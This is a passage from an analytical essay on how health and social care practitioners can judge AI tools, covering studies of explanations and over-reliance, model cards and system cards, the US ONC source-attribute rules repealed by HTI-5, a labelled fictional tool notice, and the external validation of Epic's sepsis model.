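*Critical Engagement* (2025) argues that developers should design health care AI so that practitioners can understand how it arrives at its recommendations. Practitioners could then engage with the advice critically and decide whether to keep or change their own judgment. This approach can catch errors only if an explanation shows the reasons for an output, a practitioner can recognise bad reasons, and recognising them leads her to correct the output.

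Suppose a tool reports pneumonia on a chest X-ray and, to explain the finding, highlights the hospital's label in the corner of the film. A doctor knows the label has nothing to do with pneumonia, so she disregards the finding and checks the lungs herself. If explanations usually worked like this, practitioners would catch more of a tool's errors without rejecting more of its correct outputs.

Many written explanations don't show the reasons for a tool's output, and these can do harm. A fluent explanation makes a wrong diagnosis look well founded, and a clumsy one may lead a doctor to reject a correct diagnosis.

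People also have to read an explanation to recognise bad reasons in it and so find an error. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, doubt that people study each explanation, because this takes effort. They suggest that people instead form a general impression of how competent the AI is, and that an explanation can improve this impression just by being there. Simkute (2024), in *Reimagining explainability in expert contexts*, reviewed research on experts and found that they often reject explanations as too technical or irrelevant to the task.

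### Experiments with and without explanations

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) ran one of the larger tests, with 1,626 people recruited online. Participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered logic questions from a law school admission test. They received recommendations from an AI that was about as accurate as they were. Some saw only the AI's answer and confidence, while others also saw an explanation, such as highlights on the words that most influenced the answer.

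On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence were right 89% of the time, and those who also saw highlights explaining the AI's answer were right 88% of the time. Although the averages don't show it, explanations of the AI's answer on the beer reviews and the logic questions made people somewhat more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong.

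Explanations helped people catch the AI's errors in classifying book reviews, but Bansal and colleagues point out that most people could classify those reviews correctly without help. So people may recognise bad reasons mainly when they could have done the task on their own, which is when they need the explanation least. Some participants saw explanations written by human experts. They tended to rate these as more useful, but their decisions were not significantly more accurate.

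The same experiments give some reason to doubt that people who recognise a weak argument will go on to correct the answer. In one version, the software also showed reasons for the second most likely answer whenever the AI's confidence was low. People agreed with the AI less often in those cases, as intended, but their overall accuracy did not improve significantly. They may have had the same problem as the physicians diagnosing rare blood diseases, who could doubt an answer without knowing the right one.

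In 2023 Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested whether explanations helped hospital clinicians judge the predictions of AI models. The clinicians diagnosed the causes of acute respiratory failure in written cases, and the researchers deliberately biased some of the models. One, for example, reported pneumonia in the oldest patients whatever their X-rays showed. The biased predictions made the clinicians less accurate. Some clinicians also saw heat maps of the X-ray regions behind each prediction, which could have alerted them to the bias, but the maps did not significantly reduce this loss of accuracy.

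Other studies of explanations for medical images are often weak. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, rated only eight of the studies it assessed (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias. In one of them, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time on their own, 87.7% with an AI's prediction and 88.5% with the prediction and a SmoothGrad highlight. The gain from the prediction was statistically significant, but chance could explain the further gain from the highlight. The neurosurgeons also went through the conditions in that order, so seeing the scans again might account for some of the improvement.

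Another of the eight studies compared three kinds of explanation among 118 people. Participants liked counterfactuals best, which show how an image would have to differ for the model to give a different answer. Those who saw counterfactuals reported better understanding and more trust. However, the participants were not experts, and more trust is an improvement only if the tool is reliable.

*Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* is more encouraging, but it tested only cases in which the advice was correct. When advice is always right, anything that persuades people to accept it will make them more accurate. Explanations may therefore reduce under-reliance, which is useful when the tool is good. A study would have to include incorrect advice to show whether explanations also help people catch errors.

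### Uncertainty and reasons in nurse scheduling

Hospital staff who plan shifts have to judge forecasts, and a display of uncertainty ought to suit them well. Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues (2026), in *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling*, tried one with 16 hospital staff, of whom 12 were ward managers or assistant managers and four were nurses. Their prototype forecast how much care patients would need and how many staff would be absent over the next 30 days. In some versions, a shaded band around the forecast line marked the range of likely values, so a wider band meant a less certain forecast. (The researchers constructed the bands by hand to suit the study's questions.)

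The staff understood the forecasts but had trouble reading the uncertainty bands around them. When asked which days required a change to the shift plan, they scored at least 0.94 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed days and wrongly chosen ones. Their average fell to 0.38 when they were asked on which days the forecast of care demand was least uncertain. Participants often looked for the highest or lowest point of the band instead of comparing its width, and a short note on how to read it did not fix this. Showing how well past forecasts had done helped with one question about uncertainty but not the other.

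Participants' average confidence in their decisions was 5.0 on a seven-point scale without the uncertainty bands and 3.9 with them. Lower confidence could be an improvement if the forecasts were unreliable, but someone who misreads a band may lose confidence on days when the forecast is sound. One participant asked, "what do I do with the uncertainty?" Another suggested planning spare staff for days when absences were hard to predict. A display that suggested an extra nurse on those days would probably be more useful than a band, though the study did not test one.

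The prototype also suggested six changes to a shift plan, such as giving a particular nurse the day off. Using fixed rules, it added up penalties for wrong staffing levels and broken regulations, then looked for changes that would lower the total. Its explanations named the penalty that a change would reduce most, for example "reduction of overstaffing", so they reported part of the actual calculation. Most participants who engaged with the explanations found them useful, and some said the explanations made them more willing to act on the advice. But participants accepted about as many suggestions with explanations (4.50 on average) as without (4.44).

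Eye-tracking glasses showed that when explanations were on the screen, the median share of viewing time participants spent on the shift plan fell from 71% to 64%, while the share spent on the advice rose from 19% to 24%. Participants may not have noticed this change. Rollwagen and colleagues suspect that the explanations reassured people, who then checked less themselves. That is plausible, but the explanations also added text to read beside the advice, which may have contributed to the change. The researchers counted how many suggestions people accepted, but that count does not show whether they accepted the good ones.

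Even a completely faithful explanation of this kind would leave out information a planner needs. She may know that a nurse has asked to work on a day when the software proposes cancelling the nurse's shift, but "reduction of overstaffing" doesn't show whether the software took that request into account. Several participants wanted the software to include staff's wishes, and one thought a person should look over the plan because colleagues have so many wishes.

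### Radiologists who questioned unexplained results

Practitioners can sometimes question a tool that offers no reasons for its outputs. Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022), in *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, began studying 40 radiologists at a large American teaching hospital in January 2019 and watched them make more than 1,000 diagnoses over ten months. One department used AI to find signs of lung cancer on CT scans, another to find breast cancer on mammograms, and a third to estimate the maturity of children's bones from hand X-rays. The radiologists formed an opinion before they opened the AI's result. In all three departments, the result differed from the radiologist's opinion more often than not.

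The lung radiologists regularly changed their diagnoses after looking at the AI's results. When the tool circled a spot that a radiologist had passed over, she zoomed in on it, changed the contrast and compared it with older scans. She also scrolled through the neighbouring slices of the CT scan, because a blood vessel continues from slice to slice while a nodule, a small growth that may be cancerous, ends abruptly. One radiologist rejected one of three unexpected marks and added the other two to his findings.

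The breast radiologists had similar marks on their images but mostly dismissed them after a brief look. Each assessed over 100 patients on a typical day, averaging less than three minutes per case. Their tool flagged many areas that they had already judged harmless, and a mammogram gave them fewer ways to investigate than a CT scan. They also found it harder to decide whether an abnormality was malignant than to find it, and a mark alone gave them no new evidence about malignancy. One complained that the marked tissue looked just like normal tissue elsewhere in the image.

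In the bone-age department, the tool gave a single figure for the whole hand, so a radiologist who disagreed had no particular spot to examine. Two of the radiologists said they relied more on the finger bones than on the wrist, and one said she might disagree with the tool if it was using the wrist. An explanation listing the bones that most affected the figure might have helped her check.

Lebovitz and colleagues did not have patients' long-term outcomes, so they cannot say whether the tool made the lung team's diagnoses more accurate. Dismissing a mark may also have been right in many of the breast cases. The study does explain why some radiologists could use an opaque tool productively. The lung tool directed them to a place on the scan, and they had the images, skill and time to find out what was there.

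### Checking the claim instead of the reasoning

The lung radiologists were verifying the tool's output. To verify an output, a practitioner compares it directly with the patient, the scan or the record. She can do this even if nobody understands the model, provided the evidence is available and did not come from the model itself. An explanation instead gives her some information about how the tool reached its output, and she has to infer from this whether the output is right.

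*Exploring Customizable Interactive Tools for Therapeutic Homework Support in Mental Health Counseling* (Wang, Escamilla and colleagues, 2026) describes TheraTrack, a tool for therapists. Many therapists ask clients to do tasks between sessions, such as keeping a journal or recording their moods, but have little time to read the results. TheraTrack uses the language model GPT-4o to summarise this material and links the summary to the client's original entries so that therapists can check it. Fourteen therapists each explored the tool for 15 to 20 minutes with a simulated client.

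Eleven of the 14 strongly agreed that the summaries helped reduce their workload, and eight reported strong trust in them. Some described checking the tool's output. One therapist liked being able to ask what information lay behind a connection the AI had made, so she could use her own clinical reasoning to agree or disagree. The chatbot's reply is also generated text, so she would still need to open the entries it cites. Another said she trusted the summary because the tool "supports it with raw data." She may have trusted it because she could check it, whether or not she had done so.

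The study relied on the therapists' own reports of trust and did not measure how many errors they caught. The therapists also knew that no real client depended on their reading. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that links do not guarantee a correct summary and help only if people have the time and inclination to follow them. One therapist worried that new clinicians might treat a tidy summary as the truth and leave too little room for the client's own experience.

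Links are most useful for catching statements the model has invented or distorted. They are much less useful for catching omissions, because a missing sentence has no link. If GPT-4o leaves out a client's remark about harming herself, the therapist will find it only by reading the journal, which is the work the summary was supposed to save. The therapist could read the full entries for a few clients each week to see what the summaries tend to miss. Councils could do the same with the case notes in which language models played down women's needs.

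Predictions are harder to verify than summaries because the event has not happened yet. A nurse who gets an alert at a score of 65 cannot look up whether her patient will deteriorate, but she can examine him and check the measurements that went into the score. A list of factors would help with this. If it showed that a very low blood pressure had pushed the score over the threshold, she could take the reading again and find that the cuff had slipped. The Allegheny screener whose report wrongly included a father in jail might have found the error faster if the display had listed him as a reason for the high score.

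In both examples, the practitioner uses the explanation to decide what to verify. She only has to notice that an input is wrong, not judge whether the model weighs blood pressure sensibly, which she has no way of knowing. The screeners who weren't misled by the technical fault in Allegheny were fairly good at noticing wrong inputs when the scores were too low. The experiments with highlighted words and heat maps mostly asked people to judge the model's reasoning, so they provide little evidence about using explanations to check inputs.

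### Deciding before seeing the advice

Software can also make people think before they accept advice. Buçinca and colleagues tested three ways of doing this with 199 people recruited online. Participants looked at pictures of meals and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one that had less. A simulated AI suggested replacements and explained them. Some participants saw its suggestions immediately. Others had to make their own choice before seeing the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or click a button to see it.

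Taken together, the three designs significantly reduced over-reliance compared with showing the advice immediately, but participants still followed some wrong suggestions when they would have done better alone. Participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance the most. On average, the designs helped people who enjoy effortful thinking more than those who don't, so a hospital might see the least benefit among the staff it was most worried about.

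A 30-second delay per patient would add 50 minutes to the day of a breast radiologist who sees 100 patients. Practitioners who make their own decision before seeing the tool's output spend as long on it as they would without the tool. That may be acceptable for reading a scan, if the hospital wants the AI as a second reader and not as a way to save time. A social worker would have to write her own case note before seeing the AI's draft, which would defeat the purpose of the tool.

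Deciding first also does not ensure that people weigh the advice well. All the radiologists at the American hospital formed their own opinion before opening the AI's result, but the breast team still ignored most of what the tool marked. Someone who has committed to a diagnosis may reject a correct suggestion. Conversely, a biased answer sometimes misled physicians in the rare blood disease study even after they had made their own attempt.

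Making a decision before seeing the tool's output keeps practitioners' skills in use, which reading explanations probably does not. A department could limit the extra work by requiring this only for some cases. If a dosimetrist planned one patient in ten by hand before opening the tool's version, she would keep using the skills her colleagues felt they were losing. The department could also compare the two plans to learn where the tool tends to do worse.

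## What should practitioners be told about the tool itself?

A dosimetrist who plans one patient in ten by hand will slowly learn where the tool does worse than she does, but others could also tell her. The vendor has tested the tool, the hospital may have compared its plans with the staff's own, and colleagues on other shifts have seen it fail. Unlike an explanation of a single output, general information about the tool applies to every output, so a hospital can write it down once and revise it when the tool changes.

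Nobody will read much documentation, though. The fictional nurse in Wells and Park's study deals with at least eight kinds of AI in one shift, so a ten-page document for each would give her at least 80 pages to read. A reasonable test for including a fact is whether knowing it could change what she does. That test would include the share of alerts that turn out to be right but leave out the number of weights in the model.

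### Facts that change what a practitioner does

At least seven kinds of fact pass the test. The examples are illustrative, except for the error rates, which are those of the Stanford alert.

| Fact | Example | What the practitioner can do |
|---|---|---|
| Intended use | The score predicts deterioration in adults on general wards | Refuse to use it for something else, such as deciding who can go home |
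| People it was not tested on | The developer's tests included no pregnant women | Rely on her own assessment of those patients |
| Error rates where she works | One alert in five is right, and the alerts catch one in five of the patients who deteriorate | Check the patient when an alert fires, and keep watching patients who have none |
| Data cut-off | The benefits chatbot has last year's rules | Look up anything that may have changed since |
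| Known failures | Transcripts lose words when two people talk at once | Compare those passages with her own notes |
| Latest change | The vendor replaced the model on Monday | Stop counting on what she had learned about the old model's mistakes |
| Whom to tell | A named person who can switch the tool off | Report an error and ask for a pause |

Practitioners need two figures for a tool's error rates, because each supports a different action. One Stanford alert in five is right, which helps a nurse decide how much other work to set aside when an alert arrives. The score catches only one in five of the patients who deteriorate, so a patient without an alert may still be getting worse. If staff who suspect that a patient is deteriorating wait for the score to reach the threshold, the alert will never come for about 80 of every 100 patients who deteriorate. An AUROC of 0.801 would not have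 helped them, because it does not correspond to any action at the bedside.

Practitioners also need accuracy figures from the place where they work. Suppose a tool flags 60% of the patients who will deteriorate and wrongly flags 5% of the others. On a ward where 100 patients in 1,000 deteriorate, it flags 60 of them and 45 of the other 900, so 57% of its alerts are right. On a ward where only 10 in 1,000 deteriorate, the same tool flags 6 of them and about 50 of the other 990, so only 11% are right. A nurse who moved from the first ward to the second and still relied on the first ward's figure would trust the alerts far too much.

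"Data cut-off" can mean the date when a model's training data ended, which was July 2014 for the first Allegheny models. It can also mean the time of the latest records used to calculate a person's score. A nurse may want to know whether the score on her screen includes the blood pressure she took ten minutes ago.

Some evidence suggests that practitioners need to be told how accurate a tool is. Nobody had told the Los Angeles caseworkers how accurate their chatbot was, and they rejected a lot of its good advice. Physicians in the second Pakistani trial did better when they saw an accuracy figure together with a rating of each answer. Practitioners can also hardly work out a low error rate from their own cases.

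### Model cards and a label for clinicians

The usual starting point for documents of this kind is *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, which Margaret Mitchell and colleagues published in 2019. Developers were releasing trained models with little information about how well they worked for different people. The paper proposed a document of one or two pages for each model, covering its intended and unsuitable uses, the data behind it, its limits, and its test results for each relevant group separately. An overall average can hide a failure that affects only some people. One sample card, for software that rates how toxic an online comment is, showed that an early version had done badly on comments containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", and that a later version did better.

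"Model Cards for Model Reporting" proposed short documents describing a model, meant for everyone from engineers to the people the model affects. Many of the cards now online are written for programmers who want to download a model, and they include sample code for running it. A nurse reading one would have trouble finding the two or three lines that concern her.

Mark Sendak and colleagues at Duke University adapted the idea for hospital staff in 2020. Their one-page Model Facts label resembles the label on a medicine. They filled one in for Sepsis Watch, a model that Duke had built to predict sepsis. The label gives the model's version, the outcome it predicts, the patients it is for and its results at Duke. It also has warnings, for example that staff should not use the model in intensive care without further evaluation, because nobody had trained or tested it on patients there, and that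 the hospital should stop using it if clinicians come to doubt its usefulness.

The label covers most of the table, but Duke was unusually well placed to write it because the hospital both developed and deployed the tool. When a hospital buys a tool, the vendor knows which patients were in the training data, and only the hospital may know how often the alerts are right on its wards, so neither can complete the label alone. Sendak and colleagues proposed the label without testing whether clinicians who read it made better decisions.

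### What a system card contains for a therapist

Companies that develop general-purpose models usually publish a system card with each major release, describing how they tested the model and what risks they found. A practitioner who is told which model her tool runs on might reasonably consult its system card. TheraTrack, the tool that summarises therapy clients' journals, used GPT-4o, for which OpenAI published a system card in August 2024.

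Much of that card concerns GPT-4o's ability to speak and listen, including the risk that it might imitate a user's voice. Other parts describe tests of whether the model could help with cyberattacks or biological threats. A therapist who read it through would find a few useful details. The card gives the month the model's training data ended. It reports weaker results in several African languages than in English, so a therapist might take more care over a client who keeps a journal in Hausa. A short section on health gives scores on medical questions, with the caveat that these tests measure clinical knowledge, not usefulness in real work.

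The card has nothing about TheraTrack, so the therapist would not learn from it what instructions the tool's designers gave the model, how often a summary leaves out a remark about self-harm, or whom to tell when one does. OpenAI could not have included this information, because it tested a model and did not know what other people would build with it.

A year later, the GPT-5 system card was slightly more relevant to health care. It reported how often the model made factual errors and how well it did in sample health conversations, which graders marked against criteria physicians had written. These are better tests than exam questions, but a model that answers patients well may still omit an allergy from a discharge summary. System cards have also grown much longer, and much of the added material covers dangerous capabilities, which matter to governments but have little bearing on a nurse's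 check of a draft.

Few nurses or caseworkers would learn enough from a model card to make reading it worth their time. Somebody in the hospital's IT department is more likely to read it. If the vendor names the model and version, that person can look up the languages it handles badly and test those first.

### Public records and instructions for use

The British government designed its Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, first published in 2021, mainly for the public. A public body fills in a template about a tool and publishes the result online. The record begins with a short plain summary, then covers who is responsible for the tool, which data it uses, how staff review its output and what training they need. A caseworker in a government department could learn a fair amount about her own tool from such a record. Central government departments have to publish records for tools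 that significantly influence decisions affecting the public. Councils, which employ most of England's social workers, do not have to, so AI note-taking has spread in social care without any requirement to publish records about it.

Article 13 of the European Union's AI Act requires the developer of a high-risk system to give the organisation that uses it instructions with "concise, complete, correct and clear" information, although these duties do not apply yet. The instructions must cover the intended purpose, the accuracy the developer found in testing, foreseeable circumstances that create risks, planned changes, and the measures for human oversight. Where appropriate, they must also cover performance for particular groups of people. A hospital that received all this could fill in most of the table.

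The main exception is the error rate on the hospital's own wards, since the accuracy figure comes from the developer's tests. The instructions are also addressed to the deployer, and Article 13 does not itself require anyone to show them to a nurse. A document written to satisfy a regulator will probably need rewriting before she can use it.

### American rules for predictive tools

The United States went further for a while and required the information to be available to the people using the software. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the federal health department, certifies electronic record systems. Vendors don't have to seek certification, but hospitals and clinicians need certified software for a Medicare programme that affects their earnings. Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward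 Course* (2026) cites survey data from 2024 in which 99% of hospitals and 91% of physicians reported having a certified system, so a condition of certification affects almost every hospital ward in the country.

ONC added such a condition in its HTI-1 rule of January 2024. It required vendors to provide "source attributes", facts about the origin, testing and proper use of a decision-support tool. Mondaq's *ONC Steps Into AI Regulation by Imposing Requirements for Predictive Decision Support* notes that ONC first proposed 14 attributes for predictive tools and settled on 31, in nine categories. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), these cover the tool's developer and funder, its purpose and intended patients, its training data, its known risks and weaknesses, the developer's validation and results, and the plans for maintaining and monitoring it.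 Vendors also had to manage the risks of the predictive tools they supplied.

From January 2025, then, a nurse who got an alert from Epic's deterioration score should have been able to open a description of the score. The description had to be in plain language but did not have to appear on the alert itself. According to HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024), vendors could display the source attributes directly, let users drill down to them, or link to them. Vendors also had to let selected users edit the attributes, so a hospital could have added its own results. Just before the requirement took effect, ONC's *DSI Benefits for Clinicians* (2024) suggested that clinicians ask their managers and vendors to show them the source attributes.

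On 29 December 2025, ASTP/ONC (2025), as the office was then called, proposed to abolish the requirement, which was less than a year old. One reason it gave was that vendors had reported that most clinicians lacked the time or technical background to engage with source attributes while caring for patients. The office also had no publicly available evidence that "a single doctor, nurse, or administrator" had accessed, recorded or changed one, or that the requirement had improved care, for instance by leading a hospital to remove a bad algorithm or test one on local data. It had once estimated that better-informed hospitals would choose more sensitive sepsis models and save up to $3 billion over ten years, but it now believed that such benefits were not appearing.

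The office's other reasons had less to do with readers. The requirement covered companies with certified record systems but not the many other technology companies selling similar AI tools, and the office lacked the authority to treat them all alike. Vendors said compliance was burdensome and held back innovation. The administration had also revoked the executive order on safe AI that the office had cited when adopting HTI-1, and a newer order called for removing barriers to American leadership in AI.

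The whole proposal drew more than 6,400 public comments, according to TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule*. The American Hospital Association, the main hospital association, wanted to keep the requirement. It wrote in *AHA Comments on ASTP/ONC Health Care Technology Interoperability Proposed Rule* (2026) that hospitals had described the requirement as one of the few transparency standards that helped them buy and use AI tools. It also said that the "black box" nature of algorithms had been a main barrier to adopting AI, and that information about how developers designed, tested and evaluated a tool was critical to trust and patient safety.

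Neither side had much evidence. The claim that clinicians lacked time came from a letter by the record vendors' trade association, whose members bore the cost of the requirement. The hospital association reported what its members had told it, but did not say how many had used the attributes or name a purchase that the attributes had changed. The office cited no counts, so how often clinicians opened the information remains unknown. Vendors or hospitals could have published figures if they had logged who opened the pages, but there would also be no public evidence if nobody had checked.

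Still, very few nurses probably opened them. A nurse with an alert at 65 and a patient who may be deteriorating isn't going to follow a link to 31 items about a model. This is a good reason to shorten the notice but not to give hospitals less information, because their analysts have time to read 31 items when they are choosing a tool or setting its threshold. The analysts could then put two sentences on the alert: "At this hospital, about one in five of these alerts is followed by deterioration. Most patients who deteriorate never trigger one."

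ONC's complaint about the requirement's lack of results was also premature. Hospitals do not replace their software every year, and research on whether better information leads to better purchases would take longer than the requirement had existed. The complaint about unequal treatment is stronger, because a hospital could read the source attributes of a risk score from its record vendor but get nothing comparable from another company selling a rival score. Extending the requirement to the other company would have solved this better than lifting it from the record vendor, but ONC could not extend it alone.

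### What remains after HTI-5

ONC published the final rule, HTI-5, on 28 October 2026, effective 28 December. It removed 14 of the 60 certification criteria, down from the 34 it had proposed removing. It kept the privacy and security criteria, which the hospital association had also defended. But it removed all the source attributes, along with the duty to manage the risks of predictive tools. National Law Review reports that ONC again relied on vendors' accounts of how little clinicians had engaged with the information.

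According to Legal 500's *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched* (2026), hospitals and clinicians had objected that the change would leave them to vet AI tools themselves. Vendors can keep publishing the attributes, but a page nobody has to update can be worse than none, because a nurse may read last year's results for a model the vendor has since replaced.

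A hospital can still ask for the same 31 items in its contract. Large hospital groups will probably get them. A small rural hospital has less bargaining power and is less likely to have analysts who could find the answers by testing. Hospitals also probably won't save money that they could spend on such testing. The health department estimated that the whole rule would save more than $1.5 billion in regulatory costs, but Legal 500 reports that ONC assumes in its analysis that vendors will invest their savings instead of cutting prices.

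Food and Drug Administration (FDA) rules on medical devices give vendors another incentive to disclose. Under the 21st Century Cures Act, decision-support software is exempt from device regulation if it meets four conditions. Mondaq's *FDA Clinical Decision Support Software Guidance Refresh* describes how the agency interpreted them in January 2026. One condition requires a plain-language explanation of the software's purpose, inputs, methods, validation and limits, so that a clinician can independently review the basis of a recommendation. A vendor that wants to avoid device regulation therefore has a reason to write much of what HTI-1 required. But the guidance isn't binding, and software that analyses images or gives urgent directions is likely to count as a device anyway.

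ONC has said that it may return to AI oversight in a later rule. For now, bedside nurses have probably lost little that they were using. The loss is greater for the hospital staff who might have turned the vendor's 31 items into something nurses could use.

### What a hospital panel in Geneva wanted to know

All these documents reflect their writers' own judgment of what users needed. In *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI*, Bjelogrlic, Espinhal Amaro and colleagues (2026) instead asked people at Geneva University Hospitals what was needed, in six workshops. The 31 participants, chosen from 44 volunteers, included 11 health professionals, as well as patients, carers, medical students, software developers and administrators. Between 20 and 29 attended each session.

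The organisers began without any list or technical introduction. Participants wrote on sticky notes what they liked and disliked about AI and what would make it transparent to them. Twenty-nine people also completed a questionnaire at the start. All of them had used AI privately and 24 had used it at work, yet 13 had never come across the idea of AI transparency. Without prompting, participants most often asked for the sources behind an answer, the kind of data the tool used, whether a person reviewed the output, and whether AI was involved at all. The Montefiore nurses could not get a clear answer from their employer about whether AI was involved.

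In the second workshop, participants sorted 26 possible requirements into essential, useful and accessory. The ability to request human review of an automated decision came first, with 84% calling it essential. An explanation of the main factors in a decision, documentation of the training data, and the model's confidence each got 68%. Information about environmental impact got 4%.

Participants then rated, on a scale from 1 to 10, the minimum transparency they would need before accepting each of five uses of AI: a chatbot for patients, a document summariser for clinicians, triage, diagnosis and treatment. The average rose from about 6.5 for the chatbot to above 7.7 for treatment. This fits the common-sense view that riskier uses require more disclosure, but the increase is small compared with the differences between participants, whose ratings of a single item typically varied by two to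 four points.

Before giving their ratings in the fourth workshop, participants had a briefing of up to 20 minutes on what methods for explaining AI can and can't do, but their requirements hardly changed. The fifth session was a discussion with lawyers. In the sixth, participants judged 151 concrete proposals, accepting 79 unchanged and rejecting two outright. One rejected proposal was to record AI's involvement in a prescription or care plan. This is a little surprising, because the next nurse could see from such a record where the advice had come from.

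Bjelogrlic and colleagues warn against generalising from these results, because the participants were volunteers at one hospital under one country's laws and were too few to support statistical conclusions about anyone else. They offer the workshop method for other hospitals to use, and treat the findings only as a sign that the method can produce something useful. They also note that they recorded what people said they wanted and did not observe how anyone relied on a tool.

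That last limitation matters most for deciding what to put in a notice. The organisers had told participants to ignore feasibility when they sorted the requirements, so participants had no reason to limit what they asked for. Many wanted to know the factors behind a decision, but in the experiments with heat maps and highlighted words, such explanations did little to help people catch errors. It is also unclear what a nurse would do with a full description of the training data, beyond learning which patients it left out. Still, a hospital has good reason to tell people what they ask for, even when it doesn't change what they do next. Staff who find out later that nobody told them AI was involved may stop believing the rest of the notice.

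### A half-page notice

The following notice is an invented example. Neither Fernhill Council nor its tool exists, and all the figures are made up.

> **Fernhill Notes: guidance for social workers, 22 April 2026**
>
> Fernhill Notes is an AI tool for drafting notes of visits and meetings with adults. Do not use it for mental capacity assessments. In March we compared 200 of its summaries with the recordings. Eighteen left out something important, and six included something nobody had said. If you write ten notes a week, expect an important omission about once a week and an invented statement about once every three weeks. It tends to miss what people say quietly or mention only once. Before you sign a note, add anything you remember about risk, medication or refusing care. Only four of the 200 meetings had an interpreter, so we don't know how well it summarises interpreted meetings. Write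 those notes yourself. Its information on benefits and local services ends in June 2025, so look up any rate or service it mentions. On 20 April the vendor replaced the model that writes the summaries, and our figures are for the old one. Until we publish new figures on 29 May, check every summary against your own notes. If it makes a mistake, tell Moira Kell on extension 4417. She can switch it off for your team the same day.

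The notice leaves out the model's design, its benchmark scores and nearly everything about its training. It gives the error rates as counts because "once a week" is easier to plan around than 9%. With a sample of 200, the true rate of important omissions could be anywhere from about 6% to 14%. The council should keep that range on file, but a social worker would read her summaries the same way whether the rate was 6% or 14%.

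A manager would most like to cut the paragraph about the new model, because in it the council admits to using something it has not checked. But without that paragraph, social workers would apply March's figures to a tool that may make different mistakes. The council could instead keep the old version running until the new figures are ready, if the vendor allows it.

Moira Kell's authority to act on complaints matters as much as practitioners having her telephone number. Practitioners will soon stop calling a contact who can only log their complaints, much as some Allegheny screeners gave up commenting on scores.

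A half-page notice will not overload anyone who uses one tool, but a nurse who uses eight would have four pages to read. A hospital should therefore put the most important line of each notice on the screen where she needs it and keep the rest one click away. It should also check whether staff remember what the notices say. Asking a few social workers what they do about meetings with interpreters would be a better test of whether the notice had worked than asking whether they had read it.

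Most of the work goes into the second paragraph. The average assessment conversation in the Swindon pilot lasted 30 minutes, so listening to 200 recordings of that length takes 100 hours. Somebody then has to compare each recording with its summary, decide which omissions were important, and repeat at least part of this work whenever the vendor changes the model.

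## Who can check a tool on practitioners' behalf?

Somebody has to listen to those 100 hours of recordings, but few social workers have time to do it between visits, and some people would say they shouldn't have to. Doctors prescribe antibiotics without analysing the tablets and pilots fly planes without certifying the engines, and we don't consider either reckless. Perhaps practitioners can rely in the same way on AI tools that other people have checked.

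This argument is good as long as other people have done the checking. Before a doctor can prescribe a medicine, a regulator has examined the results of trials in patients. Doctors and manufacturers report harmful effects afterwards, and the regulator can take the medicine off the market. The tablets also stay the same, so the original trial results still apply years later.

AI tools only partly meet these conditions. In the United States, AI that reads medical images generally needs FDA clearance, though a company can often get it by showing that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. Many risk scores and note-taking tools are used on wards without review by any regulator. A hospital can switch off a bad tool, but the FDA can order a recall only of products it regulates.

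The comparison with drugs is weakest on stability. A vendor can replace the general-purpose model behind a note-taking tool overnight, and last month's test then no longer covers the product in use. The FDA lets device makers get planned changes authorised in advance, but that helps only with tools that count as devices. An antibiotic works in much the same way in any hospital, but even a score that never changes can perform differently in two hospitals, because it depends on how staff order tests and record the results.

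Aviation also shows that a check can be less independent than it looks. The American regulator let Boeing employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX, and Boeing left new flight-control software out of the pilots' manuals. Regulators grounded the aircraft after two crashes. The pilots could not tell from the cockpit how thorough the certification had been.

### The Epic Sepsis Model

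Hospitals had a similar experience with another Epic score, a sepsis model. Epic released the first version in 2018, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. Healthcare workers had good reason to want it, because early treatment of sepsis saves lives and the condition is hard to recognise at first. Epic had developed the model on about 405,000 patient encounters in three health systems and reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83.

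Karandeep Singh chaired a committee that oversaw machine learning at the University of Michigan's health system, which had a licence for Epic's sepsis prediction model. According to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*, no independent group had validated the model. Singh and his colleagues did so, and *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) reports their results.

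They took 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 adults between December 2018 and October 2019. The model had calculated a score every 15 minutes. The researchers identified sepsis from federal surveillance criteria, or from diagnostic codes together with signs of inflammation and organ dysfunction, and found it in 2,552 stays. They then counted how many patients had reached a score of 6, which was within the range Epic recommended for alerts. Their published counts give this table, with the remaining cells worked out by subtraction:

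| | Sepsis | No sepsis | All stays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score reached 6 | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| Score stayed below 6 | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| All stays | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model flagged 18% of all stays but only 33% of those with sepsis. Its AUROC was 0.63, far below Epic's range.

A patient with an alert had about a 12% chance of having or developing sepsis. Before seeing the score, a nurse could have assumed about 7%, the rate across the hospital. For a patient without an alert, the chance was about 5%. So an alert should have changed her opinion of a patient only slightly, and the absence of one hardly at all.

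Even a correct alert was often no help, because the staff had already started treatment. Only 183 of the flagged patients, or one for every 38 alerts, had sepsis and had not received antibiotics in time. According to Healthcare Innovation, a nurse who reassessed patients every time the score passed 6 would have had to see 109 patients to find one case of sepsis in the next four hours. Staff also gave timely antibiotics to 60% of the patients with sepsis whom the model missed.

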